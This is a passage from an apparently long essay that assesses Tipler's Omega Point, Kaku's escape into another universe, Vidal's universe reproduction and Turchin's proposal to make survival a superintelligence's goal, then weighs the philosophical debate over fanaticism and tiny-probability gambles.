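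A simple series shows how an infinite number of thoughts could fit. Suppose a civilisation has one second left and always completes its next step in half of the remaining time. Its steps take

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1 second.

After n steps, (1/2)ⁿ of a second remains, so there is always time for another step. The civilisation would therefore never have a last thought, even though only one second would pass on an outside clock.

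Each step takes more energy than the last, however, because the minimum needed to erase a bit, Landauer's kT ln 2, rises as the civilisation's surroundings heat up. If the temperature doubled with every step, erasing one bit per step would take 1, 2, 4, 8, … units of energy, and that sum has no limit. Tipler's proposal needs infinite energy in a finite time, whereas Dyson's needed finite energy over an infinite time.

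In Tipler's proposal, the energy comes from gravity. He assumes a closed universe, one that curves back on itself so that a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to the starting point. The total energy of a closed universe is zero, because negative gravitational energy cancels all the other energy. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the energy in other forms can rise without limit.

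Heat at a single temperature can't do any work, so the collapse also has to be uneven. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, radiation travelling that way becomes hotter, and a heat engine can run on the temperature difference. Tipler calculates that these differences grow fast enough to power infinite processing before the end.

But nearly all of this processing would happen under conditions that no tested theory describes. After 144 steps of the series above, the time left is less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, at which physicists expect general relativity to fail, and infinitely many steps still remain. Tipler argued in *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation* (1992) that quantum gravity would let life grow more complex without limit at these scales, if the universe satisfies a certain boundary condition. No established theory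 of quantum gravity exists to check this claim.

### Steering the collapse

A mind also needs its parts to stay in contact, but in an evenly collapsing universe, horizons would form between them and block signals. To avoid this, Tipler adapted a mechanism that the physicist Charles Misner had proposed for the early universe. Space collapses in one direction until light can travel all the way around the universe in that direction, becomes rounder again, and then collapses in another direction. Each circuit of light requires space to shrink about 70-fold in that direction. If the cycle repeats forever, no horizons form and every path through spacetime ends at the same point, the Omega Point.

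Misner dropped the mechanism because such a sequence is extremely unlikely to happen by itself. Tipler treats this improbability as a reason to expect intelligent life at the end. *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* points out that only a vanishingly small share of possible endings have no horizons, and that the collapse is chaotic. Small nudges have large effects in a chaotic system, so intelligent machines could push the universe from one cycle to the next. They would first have to occupy the whole universe, since steering only one region would create horizons around it.

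Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argues that the laws of physics guarantee all this. Quantum theory does not allow information to be destroyed. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate completely and destroy the information inside them, so he concludes that the universe must collapse. The second law of thermodynamics then rules out horizons, which he argues only intelligent life can prevent.

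The weak point is the claim about black holes. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that many physicists, himself included, don't accept it, and if the information gets out some other way, the universe doesn't have to collapse. A conflict between accepted laws may also mean only that one of them is wrong. Tipler has also recommended the theory for its beauty, but *Colonising the Galaxies* responds that its main beauty seems to be the promise of fulfilling common human desires.

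### Recreating the dead

Tipler says that, with unlimited memory, the final computers could bring back everyone who has ever died by running exact simulations of them. They might base the simulations on records carried by light, since light from every past event eventually converges on the Omega Point.

If the records proved unreadable, they could use brute force. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of given size and energy. For a human being, the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which allows roughly 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ possible states. Because that number is finite, a computer with ever-growing memory could eventually run them all. *The Tiplerian Scenario*, a summary of the theory, places this between 10 to the power −10¹⁰ and 10 to the power −10¹²³ seconds before the end. Even the earlier moment is vastly less than one Planck time from the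 end.

The philosopher Antony Flew objected that a replica of a dead person is not that person. He said that rewarding or punishing the replica would be like holding one identical twin responsible for what the other did. Tipler replies that in quantum mechanics, two systems in the same state are interchangeable. For example, mixing two different gases can yield useful energy, but mixing two samples of the same gas yields none, and physicists can explain this only by treating molecules of the same gas as truly identical.

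This answer shows that no experiment could tell the copy from the original, but not that the dead person would have the copy's experiences, which is what someone hoping for resurrection wants to know. If the copy were made while the original was still alive, the two would have separate experiences from then on. According to Tipler, Flew conceded in 1990 that if such copies were going to exist, it would be reasonable to stretch the word "person" to cover them.

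Brute-force resurrection would also create everyone who could have lived but never did. Tipler replies that these people already exist, because he accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible history is real. But they would include people from every possible life of misery, and Tipler lets the Omega Point decide how to treat the resurrected.

Tipler's plan assumes that running the right program is enough for consciousness. He defines a person as a program that can pass the Turing test, meaning it can hold a conversation well enough to seem human. The test measures only behaviour, so passing it doesn't show that a program is conscious.

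### "AI's Will Save Us All"

In 2015 the website Edge put its annual question to a group of scientists and writers, asking what they thought about machines that think. Tipler did not mention the Omega Point in his answer.

Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, starts from the death of the Sun. He says that carbon-based animals are not adapted to life away from Earth and that no human in a biological body will ever cross interstellar space, but that AIs could. He expected programmers to achieve human-level AI within about twenty years, long before humans could colonize the Moon or Mars.

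People would survive by having their minds copied into computers. This is usually called uploading, though Tipler calls the results "human downloads" and regards them as basically the same organism as AIs. Anyone could be copied early and think as fast as an AI. When the Sun threatened the Earth, everyone remaining who wanted to live would have to be copied, and the new downloads could take a copy of the biosphere with them. AI would therefore rescue people and also be the form in which they survive. The doubts about resurrection by simulation apply to uploading too.

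Tipler sees no reason to fear the AIs. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker to argue that violence has declined as technology has advanced. He also argues that AIs would have the whole universe to expand into, and that they would leave the Earth and "never look back".

That is hard to reconcile with what Tipler wrote in 2007, when he compared intelligent life in the long run to a horde of locusts that devours all the matter in its domain. He added that no government could stop this, and that any limit on it would doom life to extinction. An Omega Point requires life to take over the entire universe, including Earth. The abundance of space may postpone a conflict over Earth's matter, but on Tipler's theory the motive for one would remain. In addition, Pinker's trend describes human societies, and Tipler offers little evidence that it would hold for machines.

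### How the theory has fared

The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule raised an early objection. Tipler, in *Genesis*, describes it in terms of a version of Bekenstein's limit that depends on surface area. A region of radius R can hold at most

πR²/(L² ln 2) bits,

where L is the Planck length. As the universe shrinks to nothing, so does the limit, and Tipler's third condition fails.

Tipler replies that this version can't apply. The radiation already in the universe would exceed the limit during the collapse at energies of about 50,000 GeV (gigaelectronvolts), far below the point where known physics should break down. Without horizons, he says, the correct limit is 2πER/(ħc ln 2), where E is the total energy, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. This is a reasonable case against the area version, but the replacement allows unlimited information only if E grows faster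 than 1/R. If the universe collapses evenly, the energy of radiation grows exactly as 1/R and the limit stays constant. The theory therefore depends entirely on extra energy from an uneven collapse.

Tipler also made predictions that experiments could test, which few writers on the far future have done.

| Tipler's prediction in 1994 | Later measurement |
|---|---|
| Top quark mass: 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
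| Higgs boson mass: 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant: at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | About 67 to 73 |

Tipler's success with the top quark is modest, because by his own account earlier experiments had already narrowed its mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV. His prediction for the mass of the Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN discovered in 2012, was off by almost five times his stated margin.

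Tipler had derived the Higgs mass from a practical problem. As the universe heats up, molecules fall apart, so life must first move its information into waves that fill all of space. This takes time, and Tipler thought life could gain time by using the Higgs field to slow the collapse. This was most likely to work if the Higgs was as heavy as theory allowed. A lighter Higgs makes the transfer harder without proving it impossible, but the theory still failed a test that Tipler himself had proposed.

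The discovery of cosmic acceleration in 1998 did more damage, because it removed the main reason to expect any collapse. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* (2000), Ćirković and Bostrom dropped the final anthropic principle's claim that intelligence must arise, but kept the claim that once it exists it never dies out, which observations could refute. They concluded that if dark energy is constant, this second claim is false for any single universe, and intelligence could last forever only by escaping to another one. But if escape is possible, a much older civilisation from another universe should already have colonised ours. They suggest this might not have happened because new universes form faster than anyone can colonise them.

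Tipler agrees that his theory is false if the universe's expansion accelerates forever, but he expects our descendants to stop the acceleration. He argues that it happens because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field from settling into its lowest-energy state. He predicts that future civilisations will convert matter entirely into energy, whereas fusion in the Sun converts only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass. As the matter disappears, the field would settle and the acceleration would end. Tipler doesn't explain how to carry out the conversion.

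It would also have to happen everywhere, including places more than 10 billion light-years away that our descendants could never reach. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, about one in each region of that size. Yet the same paper cites an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that intelligence has less than one chance in 10 to the power of a million of evolving on an Earthlike planet with single-celled life. Tipler reconciles the two by saying that the laws of physics require intelligence to survive, but this is the claim that the discovery of acceleration had put in doubt.

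### Would weakening dark energy help?

If dark energy weakened enough for the universe to collapse on its own, our descendants would not have to annihilate its matter. But Tipler's proposal requires more than a collapse.

Space would still have to be closed. If it is flat and infinite, light can never travel all the way round it, and horizons are unavoidable. Observations can't rule out a slight curvature, but by the figures Tipler cites, it contributes far less than 1 per cent of the universe's total density. Even at 1 per cent, the far side of a closed universe would now be about 440 billion light-years away. While space is at least as large as it is today, light can cover at most one of those light-years per year, so life would need roughly 400 billion years to spread everywhere, and longer if the curvature is smaller. If the universe collapsed sooner, life would not have spread far enough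 to steer the collapse.

Weakening dark energy would not make the collapse follow Misner's improbable sequence or make thought possible beyond the Planck time. If no one steered the collapse, it would end in an ordinary Big Crunch, and every mind would have only a finite number of thoughts.

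## Kaku's lifeboat: escape into another universe

The physicist Michio Kaku proposed leaving this universe, whereas Dyson and Tipler tried to keep minds running inside it. In *Parallel Worlds*, Kaku (2005) accepts Krauss and Starkman's conclusion that life cannot last forever if the expansion keeps accelerating. He reasons that a species must adapt, flee or die when its habitat fails. He thinks nothing can adapt to a universe without temperature differences, so he looks for a way to flee.

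Penguin Random House's description of *Parallel Worlds* (2016) uses the phrase "inter-dimensional lifeboat", in quotation marks. Kaku also calls it an "escape hatch" in the book's chapter on the journey.

### The eleven steps

Kaku has in mind a civilisation that controls about 10³⁶ watts, the output of ten billion stars. He thinks humanity could reach that level in 100,000 to a million years, long before the stars go out. In *What a long, strange trip it would be*, his review of the book, the science writer Simon Singh points out that we have not yet mastered the energy of a single planet.

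The book numbers eleven steps. Several are alternatives, so a civilisation would not have to take them all.

| Step | What Kaku proposes | State of the physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theory | Complete and test a theory of quantum gravity, to learn whether anything could pass through a wormhole | Candidates exist, such as string theory, but no experiment has confirmed one |
| 2. Search | Look for wormholes left over from the Big Bang | General relativity allows them, but nobody has seen one |
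| 3–4. Black holes | Send probes into a spinning black hole, then build one slowly to study it | An exact solution exists for an undisturbed black hole; a real one may differ |
| 5. Baby universe | Compress an ounce or so of matter, or heat a tiny region to 10²⁹ K | Only approximate calculations exist |
| 6–7. Machines | Reach the Planck energy, 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, with a giant accelerator or converging lasers | The principles are familiar, but the effect is unknown |
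| 8–9. Negative energy | Travel between stars by warp drive, and hold a wormhole open with laser pulses | Physicists have produced only traces of negative energy, which both methods need |
| 10. Waiting | Think so slowly that rare quantum openings seem common | Nobody could predict when one would appear or where it would lead |
| 11. Seed | Send a tiny machine with the data to rebuild a civilisation | Nobody has built such a machine, and it still needs an opening |

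The Planck energy is the level at which quantum effects should make space and time unstable. *Escape from the universe* (2005), a Prospect article that Kaku adapted from the book, puts it at a quadrillion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. The best laser accelerators of the time could add 200 billion electronvolts per metre. Kaku concludes that this method would need a machine ten light-years long, although his own figures give a little over five. A civilisation could save space by using magnets on asteroids to bend the beam into a circle around the Sun, but each pass might melt the magnets' coils. Nobody can calculate whether that much energy would open a passage until someone completes the theory in step 1.

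AI has a supporting role in Kaku's plan. He expects a civilisation, not a superintelligence, to decide to leave and work out how. The civilisation would need enormous computing power, because conditions inside a wormhole depend on the positions of all the nearby masses and on quantum effects that physicists cannot yet calculate. Like Tipler, Kaku suggests that people might upload their minds, in his version before they travel, perhaps by replacing each neuron with a transistor. The seed is the closest thing to an independent AI, because it would have to choose a world, mine it, build laboratories and raise the first generation without help. Kaku says little about the intelligence this would take.

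### Holding a wormhole open

A wormhole is a tunnel that joins two regions of space and time. The simplest kind, an Einstein–Rosen bridge, closes so fast that even light cannot get through. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and his colleagues showed that a traveller could pass through a wormhole held open by negative energy, meaning less energy than empty space contains.

Physicists have measured a little negative energy between two uncharged metal plates. Quantum fluctuations are weaker between the plates than outside, and the difference pushes the plates together. The density of the negative energy varies as the inverse fourth power of the gap, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16. Kaku suggests using lasers to squeeze nested spheres until the gap between them is 10⁻³³ centimetres. But atoms in a solid are about 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart, so walls made of atoms would stop behaving as solid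 surfaces long before the gap became that small.

Lasers can also produce pulses of negative energy, within three limits the physicist Lawrence Ford worked out in 1978. A stronger negative pulse lasts for a shorter time, a larger pulse of positive energy always follows it, and a longer delay between the two makes the positive pulse larger still. A box with a shutter could trap the negative pulse before the positive one arrives, but closing the shutter creates another positive pulse inside. Kaku says a wormhole one metre wide would need its negative energy packed into a band no more than 10⁻²² metres thick, which is millions of times thinner than a proton. There is a theory of how to hold a wormhole open, but so far it has mostly shown how difficult that would be.

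Thorne's wormhole also joins two places in the same universe. To escape heat death, travellers would need one that opens into a different universe, young enough to supply energy and with physical laws that let their atoms hold together. Kaku draws on theories in which countless universes exist, but nobody has observed another universe or knows how to aim a wormhole at one.

A spinning black hole might already contain a passage. In Roy Kerr's 1963 solution of Einstein's equations, the core of such a black hole is a ring, and a traveller who fell through it might come out elsewhere. But the traveller's own mass could close the passage, and light falling in from behind would gain enough energy to be lethal. Kaku acknowledges that most physicists think the trip would be fatal. The people who sent the probes he proposes would not learn whether the trip is survivable, because no signal returns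 from inside a black hole.

### Making a universe in a laboratory

If no other universe is within reach, a civilisation might try to make one. The idea comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe went through a burst of exponential expansion. Alan Guth, the physicist who proposed inflation, also studied whether people could start it again.

The necessary ingredient is a false vacuum, a temporary state of space that contains a great deal of energy and keeps the same density ρ as it expands. Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains its behaviour with a piston. If someone pulls the piston out and adds a volume ΔV of false vacuum, the contents gain an energy of ρc²ΔV. The person pulling has to supply that energy, so the pressure p must be negative:

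p = −ρc²

In general relativity, the pull of gravity depends on ρ + 3p/c², which here equals −2ρ. Because this value is negative, gravity repels and the region expands exponentially. Constant dark energy has the same effect at a vastly lower density.

Guth calculates that about 10 kilograms of false vacuum could grow into a universe like ours, because the negative energy of gravity offsets the energy of all the matter that forms later. Kaku's figure of an ounce is consistent with this because he assumes a denser false vacuum. A bubble of false vacuum inflates only if it is wider than its own horizon. That width varies as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the density, so the mass required (density times volume) does too. Guth assumes a density of about 10⁷⁵ grams per cubic centimetre and Kaku assumes 10⁸⁰, which reduces the mass to around 30 grams, or one ounce. Even the lower density is more than 10⁶⁰ times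 that of an atomic nucleus.

Density is one obstacle, and how the bubble begins is another. Farhi and Guth (1987) proved in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* that any spherical bubble that grows past a critical size must have begun as a singularity, a point of infinite density. Nobody knows how to make one. A bubble small enough to build without a singularity would expand to a maximum radius and then collapse.

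Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, explored whether quantum tunnelling could get around this. Tunnelling lets a system pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, so a small bubble might tunnel into a larger one of the same mass, which would then inflate. They tried to calculate the probability in two ways, but one method was flawed and the other led to a geometry that breaks the usual mathematical rules for a space. They could only conjecture that the second method gives a good approximation.

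*Dynamics of false vacuum bubbles* (2009) reports that other approximate calculations gave consistent results, but none rests on an established theory of quantum gravity. *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* also finds that a bubble that starts small enough will lose its round shape before it can tunnel. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* argues that a small bubble collapses as soon as it forms, which leaves almost no chance for tunnelling. A monopole is a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, and nobody has ever found one. Guth thought the laws of physics probably permit the process in principle, though he said the question was not settled.

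### Why the new universe pinches off

If the tunnelling worked, the new universe would expand without swallowing the laboratory, because it would create its own space rather than expand into ours. The false vacuum has negative pressure and the space around it has none, so the pressure difference pushes the bubble's wall inwards while the region inside inflates. The bubble resembles a blister on a sheet of rubber, joined to the sheet by a neck that narrows and finally closes.

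From our side, the neck looks like a black hole. *How to create a universe* recounts Farhi and Guth's conclusion that making a universe necessarily produces a black hole, with the new region inside its horizon. In *Can the Universe create itself?*, Gott and Li (1998) place the new universe on the far side of an Einstein–Rosen bridge. Nothing can cross such a bridge before it closes, so the builders could not enter their universe, send it a message or find out whether anything lived there.

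Negative energy might hold the neck open. It might also remove the need for a singularity, since Farhi and Guth's proof assumes no negative energy. But the opening would be tiny. A 10-kilogram black hole is tens of billions of times narrower than a proton. By Stephen Hawking's evaporation formula, it would last less than 10⁻¹³ seconds before exploding with the force of about 200 megatons of TNT.

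A 10-kilogram black hole also could not hold enough information. Kaku estimates that rebuilding a civilisation would take about 10²⁴ bits, but the area version of Bekenstein's limit allows a black hole of that mass at most 4 × 10¹⁸. A black hole that could hold the full message would weigh about five tonnes and last roughly ten microseconds.

### Vidal's proposal to reproduce the universe

The philosopher Clément Vidal (2008) argues in *The Future of Scientific Simulations* that intelligent life could respond to heat death by reproducing the universe, a plan that would not require anyone to cross into another universe.

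He builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, in which every black hole produces a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes with many black holes produce many new universes, so after enough generations most universes should have constants well suited to making black holes. Large stars leave black holes behind when they die, so the theory could explain why the constants of our universe allow stars, and therefore life, without anyone having chosen them.

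Vidal sees two gaps in this account. Life plays no part in it, and the constants vary at random, with no specific mechanism. Like several earlier writers, he fills both gaps with intelligence. A civilisation would simulate many possible universes, find constants that lead to complex life, and create a real universe with those constants. He compares this to animal breeding, which favours some traits without replacing natural selection. Black holes might serve both as extremely dense computers for the simulations and as places where the new universe could form.

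Smolin's mechanism is a conjecture, and Vidal leaves open how a civilisation would set the constants and how much control it would have. He also concedes that a complete simulation of a universe would be as complex as the universe and run no faster, so the builders would have to simplify. Simplifying could be dangerous. Vidal quotes an estimate by the physicist Paul Davies that changing the strength of gravity or electromagnetism by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be catastrophic for stars like the Sun. Builders who needed that precision and could never inspect the result might easily make a lifeless universe.

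Vidal says that reproduction would let life continue indefinitely, but one new universe would not be enough, because it would run down too and its inhabitants would have to make another. Suppose each civilisation makes N universes, each with a probability q of producing a civilisation that does the same. If Nq is 1 or less, the line will eventually die out, unless success is certain every time. If one universe in a thousand succeeds, each civilisation has to make more than a thousand, and the line could still end early through bad luck.

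Vidal's paper does not discuss the ethics of creating universes. Reducing Suffering's *Lab universes creating infinite suffering* states the main objection in its title. A universe that could support happy lives could also support miserable ones, and its makers could do nothing to help once it had pinched off from ours.

### Whom a seed would save

Kaku proposes sending a seed only if every passage is microscopic or deadly. If the opening were as wide as an atom, a civilisation could send chains of atoms that encode information. If it were narrower, the civilisation could send bare atomic nuclei, which would collect electrons on the other side. If even those did not fit, it could send instructions in a beam of X-rays or gamma rays, but this would require a receiver already on the far side, because a beam cannot build anything.

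The seed would travel at nearly the speed of light, land on a barren moon and build a factory to copy itself. In Prospect, Kaku describes trillions of copies spreading through a galaxy and setting up laboratories to clone the species from recorded DNA and give the clones the personalities and memories of the original inhabitants.

Kaku's 10²⁴ bits might not be enough. Divided among ten billion people, they come to 10¹⁴ bits each, or about 1,000 for every neuron in a human brain. Nobody knows whether that is enough to capture a personality. If a civilisation spanning a galaxy had ten billion people on each of ten billion worlds, each person's share would be 10,000 bits, about 200 words of plain text.

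Who survives depends on what gets through.

| What reaches the new universe | Who lives there afterwards | Is anyone from the old universe among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Living travellers | The travellers and their descendants | Yes |
| Detailed records of minds | People with the old memories | Only if a copy counts as the same person |
| DNA and a library | New members of the species | No |
| A choice of physical constants | Perhaps life of an unknown kind | No |

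Kaku says the clones would allow an entire race to be "reincarnated". Like Tipler's resurrections, this assumes that a copy is the same person, which people who think survival consists in psychological continuity may accept. The seed, which Kaku compares to an acorn, does not save the people who launch it. They stay behind in the freezing universe and may never learn whether it arrived.

Someone who holds the total view could still think a seed carrying only DNA was worth sending, as long as the new lives were good. On a person-affecting view, it would benefit nobody in the new universe, because the people it created would not otherwise have existed, though it might comfort the people who sent it.

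Kaku's reliance on other universes also weakens the case for escape. If new universes keep forming and some of them suit life, conscious beings will probably exist after our universe ends whether or not anyone leaves it. Premise 3 of the lifeboat argument, that every natural home for conscious life will end, would then be true of each universe but not of all of them together. Vidal's plan has the same difficulty if Smolin is right, because black holes would keep producing universes without any help. A seed could still preserve human memories and culture and add to the number of good lives.

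## Turchin's proposal: make surviving the end a goal of superintelligence

Dyson, Tipler and Kaku each proposed one main way to survive, and each proposal depends on physics that may be wrong. Turchin instead collects several dozen ideas in *How to Survive the End of the Universe* and does not choose among them. He proposes that whoever builds a superintelligence should make surviving the end of the universe one of its goals and let it work out how.

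### Seven approaches

| Approach | One of Turchin's examples | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Use the process that is ending the universe | In a Big Rip, run computers on dark energy during the last stages | Machines that work while space tears matter apart |
| Go to a parallel world | Send data, or a machine the size of a nanobot, through hidden dimensions | Extra dimensions, and a usable universe within reach |
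| Prevent the end | Move enough mass to change the curvature of space, at least in one region | Control over matter on a cosmic scale |
| Survive the end | Upload minds to ever smaller computers, which events at larger scales might not affect | Computers near the Planck length |
| Manipulate time | Send a tiny probe back through a wormhole and live through the same era again | Time travel |
| Dissolve the problem | Find that we live in a simulation and persuade its owners to keep it running | A simulation whose owners listen |
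| Find a meta-level solution | Build a superintelligent AI and give it the task | An AI that keeps the goal, and a way out for it to find |

Turchin thinks that finding so many ideas at such an early stage of physics may justify cautious optimism. But a long list can be unlikely to contain anything that works. If fifty ideas each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about one in 20,000. The real figure would be lower, because many of the ideas need the same undiscovered physics and would fail together.

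When Turchin posted a shorter version of the list online, one reader objected that it contained nothing we have good reason to think possible, and that some entries amounted to solving the problem by magic. Turchin replied that he only meant nobody should treat the end as final before exploring all the options. He said that in the nineteenth century the death of the Sun seemed to mean the end of humanity, but we can now see that humanity could survive it by travelling to other stars. The comparison is weak because star travel never needed new physics, while endless life in a universe with constant dark energy seems to. Another reader could not see how any of the ideas overcame the steady growth of entropy, and Turchin admitted that nobody can claim to solve that problem now.

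### What a superintelligence could add

The seventh approach covers anything that doesn't provide an escape by itself but might lead to one. Turchin includes building a superintelligence, searching for new laws of physics, and avoiding collider accidents that might set off vacuum decay. He also suggests postponing the end. If a civilisation could manipulate dark energy to turn a Big Rip into a heat death, it might have 100 trillion years instead of 20 billion to look for a better solution.

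A superintelligence would first have to find out how the universe will end. Turchin calls our ignorance of this "cosmological uncertainty" and describes two scenarios. In the hopeful one, superintelligence arrives in about 100 years and works out the answer from existing data, or quickly builds the instruments it needs, and the fate of the universe is known within a few millennia. In the other, the evidence is not available here, and greater intelligence would not help much without it. The AI would then need accelerators the size of a galaxy, or would have to wait billions of years to observe small changes in dark energy. Turchin adds that larger experiments might increase the risk of vacuum decay, so the research could itself end the universe.

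Even a perfect superintelligence could find an escape only if the laws of physics allow one. If the chance that they do is one in a million, its chance of finding an escape is at most one in a million.

The AI might not need survival as a separate goal. An AI that cared about people's well-being, with no cut-off date, would already have a reason to look for a way for them to survive the end of the universe, just as it would to deflect an asteroid. Adding the goal would change the AI's behavior only when survival conflicted with something else it valued. The important question is therefore how much weight the goal should get, and Turchin's paper does not give a figure.

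### Why the choice might be near

Turchin wants the goal settled before humanity launches its first near-light-speed probes, because sending them new instructions would be hard. If a probe left at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light and its makers sent a correction a century later, the signal would gain on the probe by only a thousandth of a light-year per year. It would take about 100,000 years to catch up, unless the probe stopped on the way. Turchin also notes that, because the universe is expanding, the region in which Earth could exchange messages with its probes a few times is smaller than the region the probes could reach.

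Some plans require scattered colonies to move huge masses to the same place, which they could not do if they were at war. Turchin imagines a doomsday weapon that sets off vacuum decay, which one party might build to blackmail all the others. He thinks if several parties had such weapons, somebody would almost inevitably fire one. That seems too strong, since he compares the situation to the nuclear standoff, which has not yet ended in nuclear war. But one failure would be enough to destroy everything the vacuum decay could reach.

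Other plans need much less cooperation. Turchin accepts that conflict would be less of a problem for a civilisation that escaped through small black holes. The urgency of the decision therefore depends on how the universe will end and which plan would work, neither of which is known.

Probes are hard to recall, which is also a reason not to launch them yet. Humanity could wait until it knows more, or build probes that stop at intervals and accept new instructions. Turchin himself says that we need to better understand the universe's fate, and our attitude towards it, before we start irreversible colonisation.

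### Long and very long futures

Turchin describes a choice in which a civilisation could either get as much value as possible out of the observable universe and accept its natural end, or spend most of its resources on a risky bet that it will find a way to survive. He calls the second option "a form of Pascal's wager", after the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that any chance of eternal happiness is worth more than every earthly reward.

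Suppose a civilisation can count on 10¹⁴ good years, but could instead wager nine-tenths of its resources on the search for an escape. If the search failed, it would have only 10¹³ years left. Suppose also that the chance of success is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and that every year is equally valuable. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The wager's expected value is therefore about 10¹³ years plus 10⁻¹² times the length of the future that success would bring.

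| Length of the future if the search succeeds | Expected years from the gamble | Better option by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ years | About 10¹³ | The secure 10¹⁴ years |
| 9 × 10²⁵ years | 10¹⁴ | Neither |
| 10³⁰ years | About 10¹⁸ | The gamble, by a factor of 10,000 |
| Endless | Infinite | The gamble, whatever the odds |

If the prize is finite, the odds matter. At one in 10²⁴, the prize would have to be about 9 × 10³⁷ years to break even. If there is no limit to the size of the prize, then at any odds above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble the better choice. If the prize is infinite, the odds stop mattering, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The civilisation should then take the gamble even at one in 10¹⁰⁰, although it will almost certainly lose nine-tenths of its future and gain nothing.

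Given Turchin's own caveats, the prize might not be infinite. He says that surviving the end of this universe would remove only one of many obstacles to an endless existence, since the next world could be finite too. Even endless time might contain only a finite amount of thought if the thinking kept slowing down. These points lower the probability of an infinite prize, but not to zero, so under the rule above the gamble is still worth taking.

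If the prize is finite, the decision depends on the probability of success. With a prize of 10³⁰ years, the civilisation should gamble only if that probability is above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷. We don't know enough about wormholes or dark energy to tell whether it is.

### The case for accepting the gamble

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

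The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson begins *In defence of fanaticism* with "Dyson's Wager", a case close to Turchin's. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that would certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria, or to one that researches far-future computers made of positronium. There is a tiny chance that the second donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson says the universe probably doesn't have the right structure for the plan to work, but his argument requires only that we can't rule it out.

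Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is to save the life, but he defends the other answer without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He argues that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are even harder to accept.

One argument uses a series of trades. Suppose someone offers the civilisation a future ten times as long as its secure 10¹⁴ years, in return for a 0.1 per cent reduction in the probability of getting it. This looks like a very good trade, and so does each later trade on the same terms. After about 27,600 trades, however, the civilisation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unimaginably long future and otherwise gets nothing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a similar story about a dying person who bargains with the devil for extra years of life.

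To avoid ending up there, the civilisation has to refuse one of the trades, even though that trade offers a great deal for a very small increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The only alternative, which few people want to accept, is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson's next argument is about scale. Someone might refuse to give up a billion secure years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any future, however long, but be willing to give up one secure second for such a chance. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying all the values in the second choice by that number gives a choice with the same structure and odds as the first, yet this person answers the two differently. They could avoid the inconsistency by refusing to give up even the second. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together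 as we like, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is better than an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit, but this also makes the value of saving our civilisation depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Saving ours would be worth almost nothing if civilisations there had already brought the universe close to the limit, but could be worth a great deal if those galaxies were empty. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that our decisions should depend so heavily on places we can't affect. For a lifeboat proposal, this would mean that nobody could say how much survival matters without knowing how much value exists elsewhere in the universe.

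Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable, because no one can satisfy them in full generality.

### The case against it

The simplest objection is that it seems absurd to give up a sure and enormous good for a gamble that will almost certainly yield nothing. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, citing a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the odds, but less clearly a reason to distrust the judgment that near-certain ruin is a bad choice.

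The philosopher Bradley Monton points out that expected value is a sensible guide when people make a choice many times, because the wins and losses average out. A person lives only once, so they will almost certainly lose a one-in-a-trillion bet. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and the world contains countless agents whose bets average out. This reply doesn't work well for Turchin's gamble. If the laws of physics forbid escape, every civilisation that tries it will fail, however many there are. And a civilisation that uses most of its reachable matter on the bet can't make it again.

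Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, defends such a threshold and applies it to the small changes in probability in the devil's trades. Beckstead and Thomas think any such threshold would be hard to defend. If it were one in 100,000, a civilisation would ignore a gamble just below it but might stake its whole future on one just above it. A slight revision to a guess about physics could then reverse its decision about whether to take the gamble.

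Fanaticism also has logical problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but every prize is finite. A fanatic with a ticket for this gamble would be disappointed by any prize and swap it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory leads to gambles like this, unless it gives up the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

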